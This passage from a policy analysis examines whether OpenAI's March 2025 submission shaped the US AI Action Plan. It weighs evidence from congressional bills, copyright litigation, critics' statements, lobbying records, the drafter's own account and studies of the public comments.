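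OpenAI also continued to seek liability protection. In 2026 it testified for a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The bill would cease to apply if Congress passed an overlapping law. Its protection was close to what OpenAI had asked the White House for in March 2025.

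### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that was the closest Congress came to OpenAI's exchange. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Lehane called many of its provisions "thoughtful and worthy of support". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

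A September draft from Senate negotiators would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Within days, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen objected to overriding state laws. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its partners asked for binding federal minimum standards that states could add to. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

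By early December, preemption had largely dropped out of the leading proposals. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In March 2025 OpenAI had offered voluntary testing in return for relief from state rules. These bills would make evaluation compulsory and leave the state rules in place, but none has become law.

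### Copyright

Fair use is a defense to copyright infringement that courts apply case by case. Judges weigh the purpose of the use (including whether it turns the work into something new), the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Companies train language models on copies of enormous numbers of books, articles and web pages. If training is fair use, they don't need the copyright owners' permission and don't have to pay them.

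In the March submission, Lehane made the legal argument that OpenAI's models learn "patterns, linguistic structures, and contextual insights" from works and do not replicate them for the public, so training creates something new without reducing the value of the originals. He also made a political argument that Chinese developers will use copyrighted data regardless of the law. If American companies lack fair use access, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over."

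The second argument is weaker than it sounds. A company without fair use can still buy licenses, as OpenAI has done with several news publishers, so the argument depends on how much licensing would cost and how many works it could cover, which Lehane did not address. Judges also do not normally weigh national security in fair use cases, so the argument was better suited to the White House than to a court.

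OpenAI asked the government to:

- shape international discussions on copyright and keep other countries from imposing their rules on American AI companies
- assess how much data American companies can get, and whether other countries are restricting it
- open up more data that the government holds or supports
- monitor domestic policy debates and lawsuits, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

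These were modest requests. Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane complained that no American statute clearly protects AI training, but OpenAI did not ask for one. It may have expected to do better in court than in Congress, where authors and film studios also have influence.

The plan partly met the request on government data by proposing wider access to federal scientific data. Its promise to oppose "burdensome regulations" in international bodies might extend to foreign copyright rules, but the plan does not say so. The plan does not address the other two requests. It refers to intellectual property only as something that AI companies own and must protect from theft.

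In the launch speech, Trump said an AI program cannot succeed if developers must pay for every article or book it learns from, which he called "not doable". He compared training to a person reading a book and added that China was not paying. According to Rev's transcript, he also said "you can't copy or plagiarize an article". OpenAI had made a similar argument, which also distinguished learning from copying and cited competition with China. But the speech did not change the law, and the plan released that day did not direct any agency to act on Trump's position.

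Authors and publishers reject the comparison with a reader. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, says the companies copied millions of its articles to build products that compete with it, and that ChatGPT could reproduce some of them almost word for word. OpenAI replied that such reproduction is a rare bug and that training itself is fair use. This is a better answer to the complaint about copied passages than to the one about competition, because a model that never repeats a sentence from a travel guide can still answer the questions people used to buy travel guides for.

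Two federal judges in California had split on this point a month before Trump spoke. In June 2025 William Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train its models on books, and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later, but mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He rejected Alsup's comparison because a model lets one person produce countless competing works, and wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

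Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated books. The company settled those claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). A company can therefore defeat a claim over training and still pay heavily for how it obtained the works.

The administration has so far left the copyright question to the courts. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*, the standard planned in the December 2025 order would include "respect for copyrights", which commits the government to little. In its March 2026 recommendations, the White House said it believed training on copyrighted material was lawful, but it acknowledged the opposing arguments and wanted judges to decide. That gave OpenAI a favorable opinion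 from the executive branch, but not a rule it could rely on.

The first appeals court decision, issued by the Third Circuit on 29 September 2026, went against the AI developer ROSS Intelligence. The court held that it was not fair use for ROSS to train a search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival legal research service. The Rio Times notes that the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the decision does not settle OpenAI's position. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

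## Did OpenAI shape the plan?

OpenAI may have influenced parts of the Action Plan, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Its March submission reached OSTP early enough to affect the text. However, other companies and think tanks had made most of the requests that the administration matched, and Trump's officials had announced their main aims before OpenAI wrote to them. Critics have a stronger case that the AI industry as a whole shaped the plan, which largely suited it.

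### The critics' case

Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who direct the AI Now Institute, said the plan was "written by Big Tech interests", according to Tech Brew's *4 takeaways from Trump's sweeping new 'AI Action Plan'*. West also told a journalist that it "reads like the wish list for Silicon Valley's big A.I. firms", according to an article the institute excerpted.

On 22 July, the day before the plan came out, Kak predicted that it would come "straight from Big Tech's mouth", as O'Brien and Swenson (2025) report in *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*. That day 95 groups, including labor unions, parents' groups, environmental justice organizations and privacy advocates, signed a resolution that AI Now had helped to organize. They opposed Trump's embrace of industry-driven policy and called for a "People's AI Action Plan" that would put the American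 public first. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre counts more than 100 signatories.

Other critics focused on who would benefit. *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) quotes Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, calling the plan "a handout to already-entrenched, powerful tech companies". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called it "yet another gift to Big Tech". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called it a "sellout" and predicted that households would subsidize power for data centers through their electricity bills, according to Dayton Daily News' *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025).

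These may be good reasons to oppose the plan, but they are weak evidence of who wrote it. An administration that wants more data centers will help the companies that build them, whether or not those companies ask. Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* also welcomes "small steps in the right direction on evaluations, research, and open-source".

Congressional Democrats warned that the plan would give technology companies "free rein to develop and deploy models with no accountability". But in the same statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, they presented the companies as targets of the administration's order on political bias, which they said required developers to "align with Trump's ideology or pay the price".

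O'Brien and Swenson of the Associated Press traced the plan's ideas to podcasts by Silicon Valley billionaires and to "the tech figures who backed [Trump's] election campaign". They mention two investors, Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, as well as Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. None of them spoke for OpenAI, and the loudest Trump supporters in the industry had long complained of liberal bias in ChatGPT. Silicon Valley's influence on the plan therefore does not show that OpenAI shaped it.

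Few critics single out OpenAI. Matthew Sparks comes close in a piece for Georgetown Law's Tech Institute. He notes that relief from state AI laws was a main point of OpenAI's March proposals and that the administration then endorsed the state-law moratorium, "seemingly in response". The timing is consistent with OpenAI's influence, but several other companies had asked for the same relief. Sparks also calls the plan's silence on fair use a "surprising snub" to the industry and suggests that Hollywood's lobbying may have canceled out the AI companies'.

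### Readers who expected worse

Some people worried about the dangers of advanced AI were pleasantly surprised. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reports that expectations had been "rock bottom" and that almost everyone its author spoke to that week liked something in the plan. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called it "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute saw steps in the right direction but regretted that the plan did not discuss humans losing control of AI.

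They liked the proposals to fund research on how models work internally, to keep CAISI's role in testing, and to track the location of exported chips. They also liked a requirement that federally funded institutions use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, called it "a far better plan than I expected".

The plan's inclusion of DNA screening counts against the claim that industry wrote the whole plan, since AI companies had little commercial reason to ask for it. Its inclusion of testing is weaker evidence, because some companies wanted the government to do more testing. Mowshowitz attributes part of the warm reception to lowered expectations, as these readers had feared a worse plan. Carson still objected publicly to the pressure on states.

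### OpenAI's access to the White House

OpenAI could reach the president outside the public comment process. On 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration, Altman stood beside Trump at the White House with the heads of Oracle and SoftBank to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers. Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help get the project built. Two days later he ordered the Action Plan. Altman had also given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and in June 2025 he publicly praised the president's understanding of AI.

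This makes influence plausible but hard to trace, because private conversations leave little public record. It also makes the March submission less important, since Trump had appeared with Altman and promised to help build data centers before Lehane asked for faster permits.

Other companies had access too. Axios reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and AMD's Lisa Su attended the plan's launch. Sacks, one of the officials Trump had told to develop the plan, was also a host of the *All-In* podcast, which helped put on the event. *AI on the Prize*, by the law firm Brownstein, mentions "close ties between the Action Plan's authors and the broader tech sector".

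OpenAI did not spend especially heavily on lobbying. It reported spending $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025, compared with Anthropic's $910,000, according to Transformer. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a study of industry influence by Dinesh, a Georgetown University student, puts OpenAI's spending from 2020 to mid-2025 at $2.6 million and Meta's at $90.9 million. Meta's total covers many subjects besides AI, and neither total includes the influence a chief executive can have by meeting the president. The figures therefore don't rule out influence, but they give no reason to suspect OpenAI more than its rivals.

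Only one case of an outsider shaping the July package is well documented. The conservative activist Christopher Rufo said he had given "some minor input" on how to define "woke AI", and Sacks publicly confirmed that he had called Rufo for a definition. Mowshowitz quotes both. No one at OpenAI or the White House is known to have described a similar exchange about any recommendation in the plan.

### When the text took shape

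Dean Ball, a policy adviser at OSTP, wrote most of the plan. He described the process after leaving the government, in the Statecraft interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*.

OpenAI submitted its proposals early enough that they could have influenced the plan. OSTP issued its request for information on 6 February 2025, according to NITRD's archive of the responses, and OpenAI sent its letter on 13 March, two days before the deadline. Ball said that by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the published version. OSTP therefore had OpenAI's proposals for roughly six weeks before most of the text was settled.

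Ball then spent two and a half months working with federal agencies. He sent each agency the recommendations that concerned it, along with the others under the same objective, and negotiated changes. Other White House offices saw the whole plan about a month before publication. Because he "held the pen", Ball could decide between agencies' conflicting requests.

He said many of the public comments were very helpful and a small number were "extremely useful". His example was specific, practical advice about power for data centers, which helped him learn the subject. He did not say who sent it. OpenAI's letter discussed that subject at length, but so did many others.

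Ball also said he had done most of his research for the plan before he joined the White House. This weakens the case that OpenAI's March submission influenced the plan, but he could have read the letter before he started the job, since OpenAI had published it and he already followed AI policy closely. He may also have reached similar conclusions independently.

Ball may also underestimate how much he owes to others, and he can speak only for his own part in the plan. If Altman or Lehane persuaded Sacks, Kratsios or Trump of something, Ball might have received it as an instruction from a superior without knowing where it came from.

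### Who else asked for the same things

If OpenAI had been the only one to ask for a measure that later appeared in the plan, that would be fairly good evidence of influence. But most of its successful requests were common ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 responses that organizations had sent. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) groups them by subject, and Just Security compares the main submissions side by side. Together they show that others shared the general aim of each of the five requests on infrastructure, workers and exports that the administration matched:

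- **Environmental review:** wider use of categorical exclusions was a recurring theme among the 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure.
- **Skilled trades:** CSET asked for more apprenticeships in technical occupations, with help from industry intermediaries.
- **Controls on China:** Anthropic and the Center for a New American Security wanted to stop chip smuggling, and most of the 194 recommendations on export controls aimed to make them stronger or more effective.
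- **Security features in chips:** respondents proposed geolocation to help enforce export controls.
- **International standards:** Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted the United States to help shape global AI standards.

The same is true of the plan's testing role for CAISI, which is close to the "front door" that OpenAI proposed. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to be able to assess any powerful model quickly, "foreign or domestic". Amazon asked for federal support for the science of evaluation. Google and CSET also wanted the government to work with AI companies on security threats.

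OpenAI's more unusual ideas, such as its proposed transmission act and compact with allies, did worse. The administration also left out AI Economic Zones, although the Center for a New American Security had suggested something similar. If officials had been working mainly from OpenAI's letter, the plan would probably have included some of these ideas in recognizable form.

The large companies did not all want the same things, so we can compare their results. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier of the AI diffusion rule, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on countries in the middle tier, and Google objected to the whole rule. The administration scrapped the rule, so Google came closest to getting its way on this point.

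Meta may have the strongest case for having influenced a specific passage. Dinesh compared seven companies' submissions with the plan and found that Meta had asked for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers, which the administration recommended exploring. Meta was also the only one of the seven to make open models a priority, and the plan has a subsection on encouraging them. That subsection is not conclusive evidence of Meta's influence, because IBM, CSET and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which were not among the seven, also supported open models.

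Dinesh argues that such similarities "should not be attributed to coincidence", because federal law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies to binding regulations, and the Action Plan is a set of recommendations. Even where the duty applies, an agency can consider a comment and reject it. Dinesh also treats the plan's tougher enforcement of export controls as a defeat for OpenAI, which is only partly right because OpenAI wanted looser rules for friendly countries but strict controls on China.

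Several organizations said the plan reflected their advice. Richards (2025), then a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that the final text contained "many of the core principles" of the Chamber's March submission. Anthropic had made a similar claim. They could all be right, since a plan can draw on many submissions that agree. But the more organizations recommend a measure, the more likely it is that the plan would have included it without OpenAI.

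### Aims the administration had already announced

The plan may also resemble OpenAI's proposals because the company told officials what they already believed. Trump's January order set the goal of sustaining "America's global AI dominance", and the February request for comments said the plan should prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on private companies. That month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

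OpenAI adopted this language. In the March submission, Lehane quoted Trump and Vance and wrote that the company "agrees with the Trump Administration" that AI creates "prosperity and freedom worth fighting for". The passage also appears in Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025). Many other submissions echoed the administration's optimism. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, written in March, noted that officials had already made clear what they would support and predicted that technology companies would get much of what they wanted.

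So OpenAI deserves little credit or blame for the plan's general direction. But it had made some of its specific proposals before Trump took office, suggesting AI Economic Zones and the transmission act in November 2024. According to Platformer, OpenAI and Meta used the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to justify policies they had sought before most people had heard of DeepSeek. OpenAI seems to have kept its existing requests and presented them in terms the new government would like.

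After the launch, the companies continued to follow the government's lead. Ball noticed that they were describing their own projects as aligned with the plan, and said this was "probably" flattery. OpenAI described its $1 ChatGPT offer as aligned with the plan when it announced the offer.

### What OpenAI failed to get

OpenAI did not get relief from state laws, any action on fair use, or financial support for data centers. These were the things it most wanted, and it would presumably have obtained them if it had controlled the text. The plan also covers topics outside the five headings of OpenAI's March submission, including DNA screening and the campaign against "woke AI".

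The plan may have left out some of OpenAI's requests because they needed Congress. Ball's account supports this, since he wanted actions that agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets. Those omissions are therefore weak evidence that the White House was unwilling to help OpenAI.

Other omissions are stronger evidence that OpenAI did not dictate the plan. The administration could have recommended faster facility clearances, temporary security waivers or priority orders for turbines without waiting for Congress, but it did not. OpenAI could still have influenced other parts of the plan.

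### Studies of the 10,000 comments

Researchers have also looked for influence across the whole set of comments. In the largest study, *The People Have Spoken* (2025), Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka used a Google language model to classify all 10,068 responses by type of author and attitude to AI, and read 45 of them closely. They discarded 485 responses as off-topic, unserious or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else, including individuals.

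The study placed OpenAI among the "accelerationists", who favor rapid development with little regulation, alongside Amazon, Meta and several venture capital firms. IBM and Microsoft put more emphasis on trust and voluntary standards, and Anthropic on safety. The study appeared in June 2025, a month before the plan, so it shows what the companies wanted but can't show whether the plan gave it to them.

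The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, compared 755 comments from organizations with the final plan. It found that the administration had met common requests for AI education, energy and data center infrastructure, and cooperation between government and business. The fight against "woke AI" came mainly from the administration itself, since few organizations had made it a priority. The plan left out copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, which many organizations had raised. The IAPP did not report how many organizations supported each measure, so readers cannot check how closely the plan followed what most of them wanted.

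*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best statistical support for the critics. It uses topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to compare the subjects raised by companies, academics and individuals with those in the plan. It concludes that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gives less space to individuals' worries about how AI will affect their lives.

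This supports the claim that the plan was closer to industry's interests than to the public's. However, two documents can discuss the same topic and disagree about it. For example, a company that wants looser export controls and a government that wants tighter ones will use many of the same words. The study also compares broad groups, so it cannot separate OpenAI's influence from that of other companies.

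Copyright probably accounts for much of the gap between the plan and the individual comments. The Institute for Progress found that about 95% of individuals' submissions concerned AI and copyright, often the effect on artists. The administration decided to leave copyright out, even though OpenAI had wanted it included, so the plan differed from most of what the public had written.
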